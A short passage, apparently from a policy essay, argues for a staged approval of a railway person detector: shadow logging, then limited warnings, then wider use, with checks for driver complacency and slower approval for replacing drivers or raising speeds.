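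The case for faster approval is stronger for a detector that adds a warning and leaves every existing protection in place. A railway could first record the detector's outputs without showing them to drivers, then allow warnings on one line in daylight, and extend its use as the evidence grows. Regulators would need to check whether drivers were becoming less attentive, and be willing to withdraw the detector if so. They should be much slower to let it replace the driver or raise the train's speed, because a person it missed would then be far more likely to be killed.
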